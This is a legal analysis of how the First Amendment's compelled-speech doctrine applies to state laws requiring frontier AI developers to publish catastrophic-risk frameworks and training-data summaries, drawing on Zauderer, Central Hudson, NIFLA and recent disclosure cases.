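# Government mandates on AI developers' risk disclosures and the First Amendment

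## The disclosure laws and the constitutional rule they meet

Three American states, California, New York and Illinois, now have laws that require developers of the most capable AI models to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. California has another law on training data, the text, images and other material from which a model learns. Each of these laws requires private companies to publish statements they might otherwise have withheld or worded differently, and the First Amendment limits the government's power to do that. How far that limit applies to these laws is unsettled. The Supreme Court has never ruled on a disclosure law for AI developers, and the older cases that lawyers cite concern things like licence plates and electricity bills.

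### What the First Amendment covers

The First Amendment provides that "Congress shall make no law ... abridging the freedom of speech". It names only Congress, but since the 1920s the Supreme Court has also applied it to the states through the Fourteenth Amendment. It restricts only government, including legislatures, governors and attorneys general, so private companies cannot breach it. An AI developer that makes its chatbot refuse a subject, or dismisses an engineer for criticising the company in public, may break a contract or some other law, but does not violate the First Amendment.

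Companies can, however, claim the First Amendment's protection. In *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that kept corporations from spending money to influence most referendums, reasoning that speech does not lose its value to the public because the speaker is a corporation. *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) applied the same reasoning to spending on candidate elections. An AI developer can therefore assert its own First Amendment right in court, though that right is weaker for commercial speech, meaning speech tied to a commercial transaction.

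The First Amendment also protects the right not to speak. "Compelled speech" is a statement that the government requires a person or company to make. The classic cases are about belief: West Virginia could not force schoolchildren to salute the flag (*Barnette*, 1943), and New Hampshire could not punish a driver for covering the state motto on his licence plate (*Wooley v. Maynard*, 1977). The Court has also treated required statements of fact as compelled speech. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), it struck down a North Carolina rule requiring professional fundraisers to tell potential donors what share of past collections had gone to charity. Corporations have won such cases as well. In *Pacific Gas & Electric* (1986), the Court ruled that California's regulator could not make a utility put a consumer group's newsletter in its billing envelopes.

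Compulsory disclosure can be lawful. Courts seldom object to requirements that companies file tax returns, issue prospectuses to investors and print ingredients on food. The outcome of most cases depends on which test the court applies, and the tests range from lenient to so strict that few laws survive them.

### Which laws are in play

California's Senate Bill 53 was the first of the risk laws. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The law applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting both the original run and later fine-tuning. Its heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, which also had, together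 with their affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the full text.

The act defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must result from the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risk from information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form.

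New York and Illinois copied these definitions almost word for word. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) recounts that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 but complained in a memorandum that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and that on 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it into line with California's law. The amendments replaced a definition of large developers based on computing power with California's revenue test. They also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*: a first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million. Illinois followed with Senate Bill 315, which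 Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It was the third such state law and, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes, the first to require an annual independent audit.

California's Assembly Bill 2013, the training-data law, is older and has no computing or revenue threshold. It covers anyone who designs, codes, produces or substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use, and fine-tuning can count as a substantial modification (AGORA, *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, 2024). A two-person firm that adapts somebody else's model could fall under it.

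| Law | Whom it covers | Main duties | Who enforces | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force 1 January 2026) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million revenue | Publish risk framework and model reports; report to the state; make no false statements; follow the framework | Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
| California AB 2013 (in force 1 January 2026) | Developers of generative AI for public use; no threshold | Publish a summary of training data | Attorney General, through the Unfair Competition Law | None in the act itself |
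| New York RAISE Act (in force 1 January 2027) | Same thresholds as SB 53, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | As SB 53, plus an ownership statement filed with the state | Attorney General; an office in the Department of Financial Services for the ownership statement | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day over the ownership statement |
| Illinois SB 315 (ownership statement from 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028) | Same thresholds as SB 53 | As New York, plus an annual independent audit | Attorney General; the state emergency management agency for the ownership statement | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day over the ownership statement |

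The AB 2013 row has a gap because the act has no enforcement clause. The law firm Jones Walker explains that the Attorney General must instead use California's general statute on unfair business practices, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The risk laws impose some duties on every frontier developer, such as reporting serious incidents, but their million-dollar penalties apply only to large ones. A smaller frontier developer that wanted to challenge one of these laws might therefore struggle to show that it faces much threat of enforcement.

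The three risk laws also differ in ways that could matter in court. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. All three require notice within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, and it lets the new office within the Department of Financial Services consider further publication requirements by regulation. New York can therefore compel more speech without another vote in the legislature.

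A ruling on one of these laws will carry a good deal of weight in cases about the others because their wording is so similar, but it will not settle those cases. California, New York and Illinois are in different federal appeals circuits (the Ninth, Second and Seventh), and none of those courts has to follow another, so only the Supreme Court could impose a single answer.

### Federal proposals

Congress could pre-empt, or override, the state laws, and SB 53 expressly yields to any federal law that does so. The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, which Representatives Anna Eshoo and Don Beyer first introduced in December 2023, would have the Federal Trade Commission set standards for what developers must disclose about their training data and how they trained their models. That version lapsed when its Congress ended in January 2025, and a later version has to pass both chambers. A House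 draft would instead pre-empt state laws on AI. As of early October 2026, neither proposal had become law.

A White House executive order of late 2025 seeks to limit the effect of state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Such an order can put legal and financial pressure on states, but it cannot repeal their statutes.

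Each state risk law lets officials designate a federal standard that developers may follow instead of the state's own incident-reporting rules, provided the federal standard is at least about as strict. In Illinois, compliance with the federal standard can substitute for compliance with the whole act, but only if that standard also includes comparable third-party audits. A federal disclosure law would remove the patchwork of state laws, but it would raise the same First Amendment question about compelled speech.

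### Four kinds of duty

These statutes combine obligations that a court might well treat separately. A single sentence of SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its frontier AI framework, the document on how it handles catastrophic risk. Writing and publishing the framework look like speech, while implementing and complying with it look more like running a business.

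**Publishing a statement** is the clearest case of compelled speech, because the company speaks in its own name on its own website. The required content ranges from the languages a model supports to the results of an assessment of catastrophic risk. A developer may redact trade secrets or security details, but it is then also compelled to describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* extends the duty to someone else's opinion, requiring a developer to publish a summary of the auditor's findings and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. This somewhat resembles requiring a utility to include a consumer group's newsletter in its billing envelopes, though a developer picks its own auditor and the utility did not pick the consumer group.

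**Filing a report with an agency** is also compelled speech, but it is addressed to officials. Large developers must send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, by default every three months, and all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents. The statutes exempt these reports from public-records requests. The usual objection to compelled speech, that the state has made a company its mouthpiece, is much weaker when the company's customers never see the document. In New York and Illinois, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current statement of its ownership, addresses and contacts on file. Although this information is routine, the requirement works somewhat like a licence.

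Requiring a developer to **refrain from a statement** restricts its speech. All three risk laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, but exempt statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. States have always been able to punish fraud, but a statement does not lose First Amendment protection merely because it is false. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against lying about military medals. The ban also interacts awkwardly with the duty to publish, because a developer that must put a risk assessment on its website faces a penalty if a court finds the assessment misleading and unreasonable.

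**Running an internal process** covers everything a company must do whether or not anyone hears about it. The company must follow its framework and review it each year. California and Illinois also require an anonymous internal channel for safety staff to raise concerns, and Illinois requires the developer to open its records to an auditor. Governments regulate conduct like this all the time, and the First Amendment rarely comes up. The duty to follow a framework is more complicated because the developer writes the rules that bind it. A large developer that breaks its own framework faces the same maximum penalty as one that never published a framework. A state can say it is enforcing a safety practice the company chose. The company can answer that the state is punishing it for what it wrote, and that the safe course is to promise as little as possible. Both descriptions seem fair to me in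 ordinary language, which is part of why the legal line is hard to draw.

### How a challenge reaches a court

A developer that faces a credible threat of enforcement can challenge one of these laws in court before violating it. States are immune from most suits in federal court, so the developer sues the official who would enforce the law. xAI therefore named Rob Bonta, California's Attorney General, when it asked a federal court to stop him from enforcing AB 2013. A challenger to New York's ownership statement requirement would also have to consider whether to sue an official at the Department of Financial Services.

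Lawsuits take years, so plaintiffs usually ask for a preliminary injunction, a court order that blocks a law during the case. Under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the plaintiff must show that it is likely to win, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, that the balance of hardships favours it, and that an injunction would serve the public interest. In speech cases the first requirement matters most, because the Supreme Court has treated even a brief loss of First Amendment freedom as irreparable harm. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported that xAI lost its motion in March 2026 because it had not shown that it was likely to succeed. A ruling at this stage is a prediction, so the company could still win the case.

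If one developer wins an injunction, the state might still enforce the same law against its competitors. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal courts probably lack the power to issue injunctions broader than the plaintiffs need.

Much also depends on whether the challenge is facial or as-applied. In a facial challenge, the plaintiff asks the court to strike down a statute, or a provision of it, for everyone. In an as-applied challenge, the plaintiff asks only for a ruling that the law is unconstitutional in their own circumstances. Courts deliberately make facial challenges hard to win because they require judges to rule on situations that have not arisen. Outside speech cases, the plaintiff generally has to show that the law has no constitutional applications. The standard is easier to meet in First Amendment cases, where the plaintiff has to show that the law's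 unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones.

*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), about Florida and Texas laws on social media, shows how demanding even the easier version is. The lower courts had concentrated on the big platforms' main feeds. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because nobody had worked out what else the laws covered, direct messages for example, and whether those applications were valid. Under the same analysis, the mundane items in SB 53's transparency reports count in the state's favour. A developer that objects to summarising its assessment of catastrophic risk would have to explain why that objection should also invalidate the duty to state a release date. It could instead challenge only the provision it objects to. The severability clauses in the California and New York risk laws make that the more natural choice, because they preserve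 the rest of the statute if a court strikes out a part.

An as-applied challenge avoids that accounting, but it needs evidence about the company itself that shows which document and which sentence are at issue and what harm would result. The judge who denied xAI's motion criticized its "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. To provide specific evidence, a developer may have to show a court, under seal if the judge allows it, the information it wants to keep from the public.

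## How courts choose the test for a compelled disclosure

The choice of test largely determines whether a disclosure law survives a challenge. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) observe in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that laws rarely survive strict scrutiny, whereas most disclosure laws survive the lenient test that courts apply to factual commercial statements. Lawyers on both sides therefore put much of their effort into classifying the required statement, and they argue about whether the law does any good only later, if at all.

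### The order of the questions

A court first asks whether the law compels speech or regulates conduct. Courts treat many business and professional rules that incidentally require speech as rules about conduct. In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), for example, the Supreme Court upheld a Pennsylvania law requiring doctors to explain the risks of an abortion before performing one, because it saw the law as part of the regulation of medicine. A law that dictates a statement for its own sake is content-based, so courts apply strict scrutiny by default.

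To avoid strict scrutiny, the government usually argues that the speech is commercial. If the court agrees, it asks whether the required statement is purely factual and uncontroversial and concerns the company's own goods or services. If so, the requirement may qualify for the Zauderer test, which comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Courts review other commercial speech rules under the Central Hudson test, named after a 1980 case. Even under Zauderer, a disclosure requirement fails if it is unduly burdensome.

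| Test | When courts apply it | What the government has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Compelled speech that is not commercial | A compelling interest, and a law narrowly tailored to it |
| Central Hudson | Commercial speech that does not qualify for Zauderer | A substantial interest, which the law directly advances without being more extensive than necessary |
| Zauderer | Required commercial statements that are purely factual and uncontroversial | A reasonable relation to an adequate interest, and a duty that is neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome |

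Sokhansanj and Arnold note that some judges instead start with Central Hudson and uphold the law if it passes. Those judges then don't have to decide whether Zauderer applies.

The government bears the burden of justification under all three tests, including, since *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004), at the preliminary injunction stage. The tests differ in how much evidence it needs. Under strict scrutiny, a state usually loses if it could have achieved as much with less interference in speech. Under Central Hudson, it must show that the harm is real and that the law will reduce it to a material degree (*Edenfield v. Fane*, 1993). The law also must not be "more extensive than necessary," but under *Board of Trustees v. Fox* (1989) this requires only a reasonable fit between means and end. Under Zauderer, the state can often rely on common sense.

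### The rule against compelled speech

The presumption against compelled speech grew out of cases about belief. In *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943), Jehovah's Witnesses challenged a rule requiring students to salute the flag because they regarded the salute as worship of an image. The Supreme Court had upheld a similar rule in Pennsylvania three years earlier, but it reversed itself and held that no official may prescribe what is orthodox in politics, religion or other matters of opinion, or force people to profess it.

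*Wooley v. Maynard* (1977) extended the rule beyond compelled statements of belief. George Maynard, another Jehovah's Witness, had spent 15 days in jail after covering the motto "Live Free or Die" on his licence plate. New Hampshire had not asked him to recite the motto or agree with it, but the Court held that the state could not make him display its message on his car. The state argued that the motto helped police identify passenger cars, but the plate's letters and numbers already did that.

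*Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988) matters more for risk disclosures because the compelled statement was a number, the share of a fundraiser's past collections that had reached charity. North Carolina argued that the statement was factual and commercial. The Court answered that an appeal for donations is bound up with advocacy for the cause, so the whole appeal gets full protection. It also held that compelled facts burden a speaker just as compelled opinions do, and compared the rule to a hypothetical law requiring anyone speaking in favour of a public project to begin with the average cost overrun on similar projects. The state could instead publish the financial reports that fundraisers already filed, and prosecute fraud.

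A state defending a disclosure law must therefore show why the speech belongs in a category with weaker protection, even if the required sentence is true.

### How commercial speech came to have two tests

Until 1976 the Supreme Court gave advertising no First Amendment protection. It began protecting advertising mainly because consumers benefit from the information in it, and that rationale has shaped the tests ever since.

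The intermediate test comes from *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980), which concerned a ban on advertising. During the fuel shortage of 1973, New York's utilities regulator ordered electricity companies to stop advertising that promoted the use of electricity, and it kept the order in place after the shortage ended. The Court first checked that the advertising concerned a lawful activity and was not misleading, since a state may ban commercial speech that fails either condition. It then accepted that saving energy was a substantial interest and that the ban directly advanced it. The ban failed because it was broader than necessary and also stopped companies from promoting efficient equipment such as heat pumps. The Court suggested compelled disclosure as a milder alternative, in which the regulator might require advertisements to include information about efficiency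 and cost.

Five years later the Court had to decide what test such a disclosure should meet. Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, had placed a newspaper advertisement to find women injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device. The advertisement included a drawing of the device and some legal advice, and promised that clients who recovered nothing would owe no legal fees. Ohio reprimanded him for the drawing, for soliciting business through the advice, and for failing to mention that clients who lost might still owe court costs.

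The U.S. Supreme Court applied Central Hudson to Ohio's restrictions on the drawing and the advice in Zauderer's advertisement, and ruled for him on both because Ohio had no evidence that such illustrations mislead people. Zauderer argued that the requirement to include a sentence about costs called for the same scrutiny, but the Court disagreed. The disclosure requirement did not stop him from telling the public anything, and his interest in keeping a particular fact out of his advertising was "minimal". The requirement therefore only had to be reasonably related to preventing deception. Ohio did not need a survey to prove that ordinary readers confuse "fees" with "costs", nor did it have to choose the least restrictive means or address every part of the problem at once.

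Justice Brennan, joined by Justice Marshall, thought the majority had exaggerated the difference between making people speak and silencing them. He would have made Ohio show that each required disclosure directly advanced a substantial interest. He especially objected to making lawyers advertise their percentage fee. Zauderer's standard contract gave him a third of any settlement before trial, 40 per cent once a trial began and 45 per cent if there was an appeal, so a single advertised figure might itself mislead. Developers can raise a similar objection to any law that makes them summarise a model's behaviour in one number.

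*Milavetz, Gallop & Milavetz v. United States* (2010) confirmed the lenient test. A 2005 statute required firms that help consumers file for bankruptcy to say so in their advertisements and to call themselves debt relief agencies. A Minnesota law firm objected that the label was confusing. The Court upheld the requirement because advertisements that promise debt relief without mentioning bankruptcy are inherently misleading, and it did not require proof that this firm had misled anyone. The statute also let firms vary the wording and add their own explanations.

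### The limits the Court set in 2018

California lost in the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018) (*NIFLA*). The state had aimed two notices at crisis pregnancy centres, organisations that counsel women against abortion. Licensed clinics had to tell clients that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion, and give a telephone number. Unlicensed centres had to state, on their premises and in all their advertising, that they had no licence and no licensed medical provider. State law also set the languages for each notice, which numbered 13 in Los Angeles County.

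The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against both notices, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra*. The appeals court had upheld the notice for licensed clinics as "professional speech", a category the Supreme Court refused to recognise. The majority also held that Zauderer did not cover that notice, because it described the state's services rather than the clinic's own and mentioned abortion, "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* notes that the law failed even if intermediate scrutiny applied. California could have told women about its services through its own publicity campaign, and it had exempted many other clinics that treated the same women.

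The notice for unlicensed centres was about the centres themselves, so it more closely resembled Ohio's sentence about costs. The Court assumed that Zauderer's lenient test applied and struck the notice down anyway. California had to prove that the notice was neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome, and the Court found that the state had shown only a hypothetical problem. The notice would also have been a considerable burden, because a centre that wanted to put two words on a billboard would have had to surround them with the state's much longer text, in several languages.

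*NIFLA* left the meaning of "controversial" unclear. The word could describe a statement whose truth is disputed, or one about a subject that bitterly divides people. The majority's remark about abortion suggests the second reading, since nobody doubted that California offered the services. But the majority also wrote that it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings or factual, uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products. Lower courts have had to decide how broadly to read that statement, and courts in the Ninth Circuit have not all agreed.

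### How far commercial speech reaches beyond advertising

The Supreme Court has often described commercial speech as speech that does no more than propose a commercial transaction. In *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983), it went further and treated a condom manufacturer's pamphlets about venereal disease as commercial because they were advertisements, mentioned a product and had an economic motive. A compulsory report fits this description poorly. It may discuss a product, but the company publishes it because the law requires it, perhaps on a page that few customers visit.

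The D.C. Circuit's *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015) shows how much this can matter. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed companies that use gold, tantalum, tin or tungsten to investigate whether the metal came from the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) or its neighbours, where armed groups were partly funded by the mineral trade. A company that could not rule out a link to those groups had to state, in a report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and on its website, that its product had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". On First Amendment grounds, the manufacturers objected only to that phrase, not to investigating their suppliers or listing the products.

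Two of the three judges declined to apply *Zauderer*, holding that it covers only advertising and point-of-sale labels. They did not decide whether the report was commercial speech. They counted thirteen references to advertising in the four pages of *Zauderer* on disclosure. They also relied on *Hurley* (1995), a case about a Boston parade, in which the Supreme Court wrote that, outside commercial advertising, business corporations also have the right to avoid making unwelcome statements of fact.

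The best argument for defining commercial speech narrowly is that neither a profit motive nor a commercial subject is enough to make speech commercial. Newspapers make money, and their business pages discuss products and companies, yet they have full First Amendment protection. The state can also fairly ask a company that has chosen to address its customers to supply what it left out, but a company that would have stayed silent is in a different position. The Supreme Court drew on a similar idea in *United States v. United Foods* (2001), when it distinguished *Zauderer* as a case about voluntary advertising and ruled that a mushroom producer did not have to pay for generic mushroom advertisements.

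Judge Srinivasan, dissenting in the conflict-minerals case, argued for a broader category. He reasoned that if the law protects commercial speech because consumers learn from it, the format should not matter, since people decide what to buy or invest in partly from websites and annual reports. He pointed out that under the majority's rule, a state that required a sentence on every package would face the lenient test, while one that required the same sentence once a year on a website would face a harder test, even though any company would prefer the website. The majority replied that this anomaly came from an earlier ruling that had stretched Zauderer to labels, but the anomaly's origin does not make it more sensible.

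The D.C. Circuit did not decide whether strict scrutiny or Central Hudson applied instead, because it thought the rule failed even Central Hudson. As an alternative ground, it held that the rule would fail even under Zauderer, because the government had not proved that it would work. The SEC had estimated that compliance would cost $3 billion to $4 billion at first and at least $207 million a year afterwards, and had conceded that it could not quantify the benefits. Congress had held no hearings on the provision's likely effect, and there were reports that companies were avoiding the region altogether and putting miners out of work.

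Other courts have set different limits on when Zauderer applies. The Fifth Circuit applied it in 2023 to an SEC rule that made companies explain why they were buying back their shares, even though such explanations appear in securities filings. The Ninth Circuit has since treated some required reports as noncommercial speech. The judge in xAI's case, by contrast, thought that training-data summaries were probably commercial because they help people compare models. The D.C. Circuit's ruling does not bind the courts that would hear challenges to the California, New York or Illinois risk laws, but developers have good reason to cite it because each of those laws requires publication on a website.

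### What Zauderer covers

Judges disagree about when *Zauderer* applies, even to speech that everyone agrees is commercial. The fullest debate is in the D.C. Circuit's *American Meat Institute v. United States Department of Agriculture* (2014). A 2013 rule required labels on cuts of meat to state where the animal was born, raised and slaughtered, with wording such as "Born in Canada, Raised and Slaughtered in the United States". Meat packers objected largely to the cost, since they could no longer use one general label for a mixed batch. The government was not trying to correct misleading advertising, so the full court had to decide whether *Zauderer* also covers disclosures required for other purposes. Nine of the eleven judges upheld the rule, but they did not all agree on why.

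Judge Williams, for the majority, held that Zauderer extends to disclosures that do not correct deception. Judge Rogers, who joined much of his opinion, gave the clearest defence of Zauderer as a separate, lenient rule for all factual commercial disclosures. In her view, a required disclosure serves the First Amendment's purpose by giving consumers more information, while a ban works against it by taking information away. The seller's interest in withholding a fact is also equally small whether the state wants to correct a false impression or simply to inform. The majority noted that routine disclosures of ingredients, fibre content and washing instructions have gone unchallenged for decades. Few of these exist to cure deception, so a narrower reading of Zauderer would put most of them in doubt.

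Judge Kavanaugh, who voted for the same result, read *Zauderer* as an application of *Central Hudson* to disclosures. In *Zauderer*, the Court began by setting out *Central Hudson* and said it must apply that case's teachings. On his reading, "factual", "uncontroversial" and "not unduly burdensome" define a reasonable fit when the state compels speech instead of restricting it, and the government still needs a substantial interest. He reasoned that informing consumers cannot be that interest by itself, since every disclosure law does so. Otherwise a state could make doctors disclose whether they had ever performed an abortion, or business owners their political affiliation. He found a substantial interest in Congress's long history of supporting American farmers against foreign competition. Kavanaugh has sat on the Supreme Court since October 2018, so his view may carry more weight than a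 concurrence normally would.

Judge Brown, dissenting with Judge Henderson, would have limited *Zauderer* to disclosures that prevent deception. The sentence in *Zauderer* that begins "we hold" supports her reading, since it mentions only the state's interest in preventing deception of consumers, and *Milavetz* also concerned misleading advertising. The limit can also be defended on principle. A state can ban misleading commercial speech outright, so requiring a correction instead is less restrictive, but a company that has misled nobody has done nothing to justify the intrusion. That argument does not quite fit the facts of *Zauderer*, however, because the Supreme Court never found the lawyer's advertisement deceptive enough to ban, as the majority in *American Meat Institute* observed.

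I think Rogers explains the reasoning in *Zauderer* better, while Brown explains its holding better, which is roughly why the dispute has lasted. Confining the test to deception is still a minority position, according to Sokhansanj and Arnold, but it somewhat influences even judges who do not adopt it. The judge in xAI's case chose *Central Hudson* partly because the Supreme Court has so rarely applied *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising.

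Rogers and Kavanaugh both upheld the meat labels, but their readings differ in practice when the state's interest is weak or when the parties dispute whether the disclosure will work. The D.C. Circuit majority reasoned that a state which wants consumers to know a fact hardly needs to prove that telling them will help, because disclosure achieves that aim almost by definition. The argument is much less convincing when the disclosure is meant to lead to something else, such as peace in the Congo or fewer catastrophes. A state defending a risk law therefore has an incentive to describe its purpose as informing the public, and a challenger has an incentive to ask what further aim the information serves.

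Judges also disagree about what "purely factual and uncontroversial" means. In the conflict-minerals case, the D.C. Circuit majority held that "conflict free" failed this requirement because the phrase assigned moral responsibility for a war, even to companies that condemned it. Srinivasan answered that the statute defined the phrase and that a company could explain the definition right next to it. The majority rejected this argument because a legislature could define "fair trade" or "environmentally sustainable" however it liked and then make companies say they fell short. It also noted that accepted facts can change. In the 1970s, federal regulators stopped egg producers from advertising that eating eggs does not raise cholesterol, and by 2015 a government advisory committee was making a similar claim to the producers'.

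### One sentence under all three tests

Suppose a state requires every company that sells access to an AI model to put a sentence like this on its subscription page: "This model scored 71 per cent on the Standard Biology Test." The test is public, and anyone with access to the model can repeat it. The legislature says it wants buyers to be able to compare models and the public to know which models might help someone make a biological weapon.

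The law plainly compels speech, and most judges would probably call that speech commercial because the sentence describes a product on the page that sells it. If a judge disagreed, **strict scrutiny** would apply and the state would probably lose. Preventing biological attacks is surely a compelling interest, but the state would have to explain why a less restrictive approach would not work as well. It could buy a subscription, run the test and publish the score itself, as North Carolina could have published the fundraisers' figures.

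Under *Central Hudson*, the result would depend on which purpose the state could support. The sentence helps buyers compare models, and one line on a web page is a modest way to do that, though a judge who agreed with Kavanaugh would want a stronger reason than satisfying buyers' curiosity. To rely on preventing attacks, the state would need evidence that publishing scores changes what developers or users do. The company could argue that the effect is speculative, or that a high score would advertise the model to would-be attackers. With no evidence either way, the state could lose on that purpose, as the SEC did.

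Under **Zauderer**, the state would probably win without any such evidence, at least if it relied on the purpose of informing buyers. The score is a fact about the company's own product, and the required sentence is short. The company's best reply would be Brennan's point about percentage fees. If the model scored 71 per cent on a first attempt and 85 per cent when it could search the web, for example, the company could argue that one number gives the wrong impression. The state could largely answer this by letting the company add an explanation.

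That victory depends on the court accepting that Zauderer applies to more than preventing deception. If the court disagrees, the state needs a misleading advertisement for the disclosure to correct, such as one that calls the model an expert biologist when it has failed the test. Without one, the court would apply Central Hudson instead. In the D.C. Circuit, moving the sentence to an annual report on the company's website would also rule out Zauderer, and the state might then face strict scrutiny.

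The wording also matters. If the legislature added "and could therefore help users to build biological weapons", the sentence would go beyond reporting a result. Experts could disagree about whether the conclusion follows from the score, and the company could say that the state was making it condemn its own product. A court might well decide that the longer sentence was neither purely factual nor uncontroversial, in which case the state could not rely on Zauderer under any of the three readings.

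## Facts, judgements and warnings in recent disclosure cases

A test score is among the most factual statements a law can require. Legislatures often also want companies to provide explanations, forecasts, or warnings worded by officials. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, has decided many of the recent cases about such statements. Its fullest decision is *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*. On 9 November 2026, a divided panel ruled that California could for now keep collecting companies' figures for their own greenhouse gas emissions, but probably could not make them report their suppliers' emissions or publish assessments of climate risk.

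### Emissions figures and climate-risk reports

Governor Newsom signed the two laws at issue in October 2023. The Climate Corporate Data Accountability Act (SB 253) covers American companies that do business in California and have annual revenue above $1 billion. The Climate-Related Financial Risk Act (SB 261) has a lower threshold of $500 million. The court estimated that SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026).

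SB 253 requires covered companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions every year. The usual accounting standard divides these into "scopes". Scope 1 covers emissions from sources the company owns or controls, Scope 2 covers emissions from producing the energy it buys, and Scope 3 covers all other emissions up and down its supply chain. For a chain of bakeries, Scope 1 would include emissions from the gas burned in its ovens, Scope 2 those from generating its electricity, and Scope 3 those from the farms that grow its wheat.

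SB 261 requires a company to publish a narrative report on its website every two years, describing the financial risks it faces from climate change and what it is doing about them. According to Mondaq's *District Court Rejects First Amendment Challenge To California Climate Disclosure Requirements* (2025), the report must follow an existing framework covering governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets.

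Business groups led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce sued in 2024, and in August 2025 Judge Otis Wright of Los Angeles refused to block either SB 253 or SB 261. He declined to treat the reports like securities filings, which are part of a wider regulatory scheme, because both laws also apply to companies that sell no securities to the public. He classified both reports as commercial speech and applied Zauderer to SB 253 because it required uncontroversial facts. He applied intermediate scrutiny to SB 261 because it required subjective predictions, as Montoya recounts in *Ninth Circuit's January 9, 2026 Hearing on SB 261*.

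Judges Jacqueline Nguyen, Mark Bennett and Kiyo Matsumoto heard the appeal. At the hearing, they explored where standardised data ends and judgement-based narrative begins, according to FBT Gibbons' *After Ninth Circuit's SB 261 Oral Argument* (2026). Judge Nguyen's majority opinion kept Judge Wright's distinction but made much more depend on it.

**A company's own emissions.** The majority held that Scope 1 and Scope 2 figures are commercial speech. It compared them to "product warnings in capital markets", since high emissions may signal lower returns (quoted in WilmerHale, *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed*, 2026). The figures are facts about the company's own operations and are relevant to investment decisions. Reporting them does not require a company to accept blame, take a moral position or endorse the state's climate policy. The majority did not decide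 whether Zauderer applied, because it thought the requirement would probably pass intermediate scrutiny.

California put forward several interests, and the majority accepted that giving investors accurate figures and reducing emissions were both substantial. It credited studies that found emissions fell by roughly 7 to 8 per cent where governments required Scope 1 and Scope 2 reporting. The SEC had no comparable evidence when it defended its conflict-minerals rule.

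The majority left the requirement in place even though it rejected a further interest, in preventing misleading claims. As Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains, the state had not shown that companies that discuss climate change routinely mislead people. The judges also did not think it inherently misleading for a company to cultivate a green image while lobbying against climate laws.

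**Supply-chain emissions.** The majority ruled against the Scope 3 requirement. It applied strict scrutiny because it thought the conduct of independent suppliers and customers was too loosely connected to the reporting company's own operations and transactions for the report to count as commercial speech. Companies would have had to collect data from their suppliers or rely on industry averages, and the majority thought neither method was likely to be accurate enough to justify compelling the disclosure. It also considered a supplier's emissions too remote from a company's financial risk to matter much to investors, and it found no evidence that Scope 3 reporting reduces emissions. It named voluntary reporting and the state's own estimates as less burdensome alternatives.

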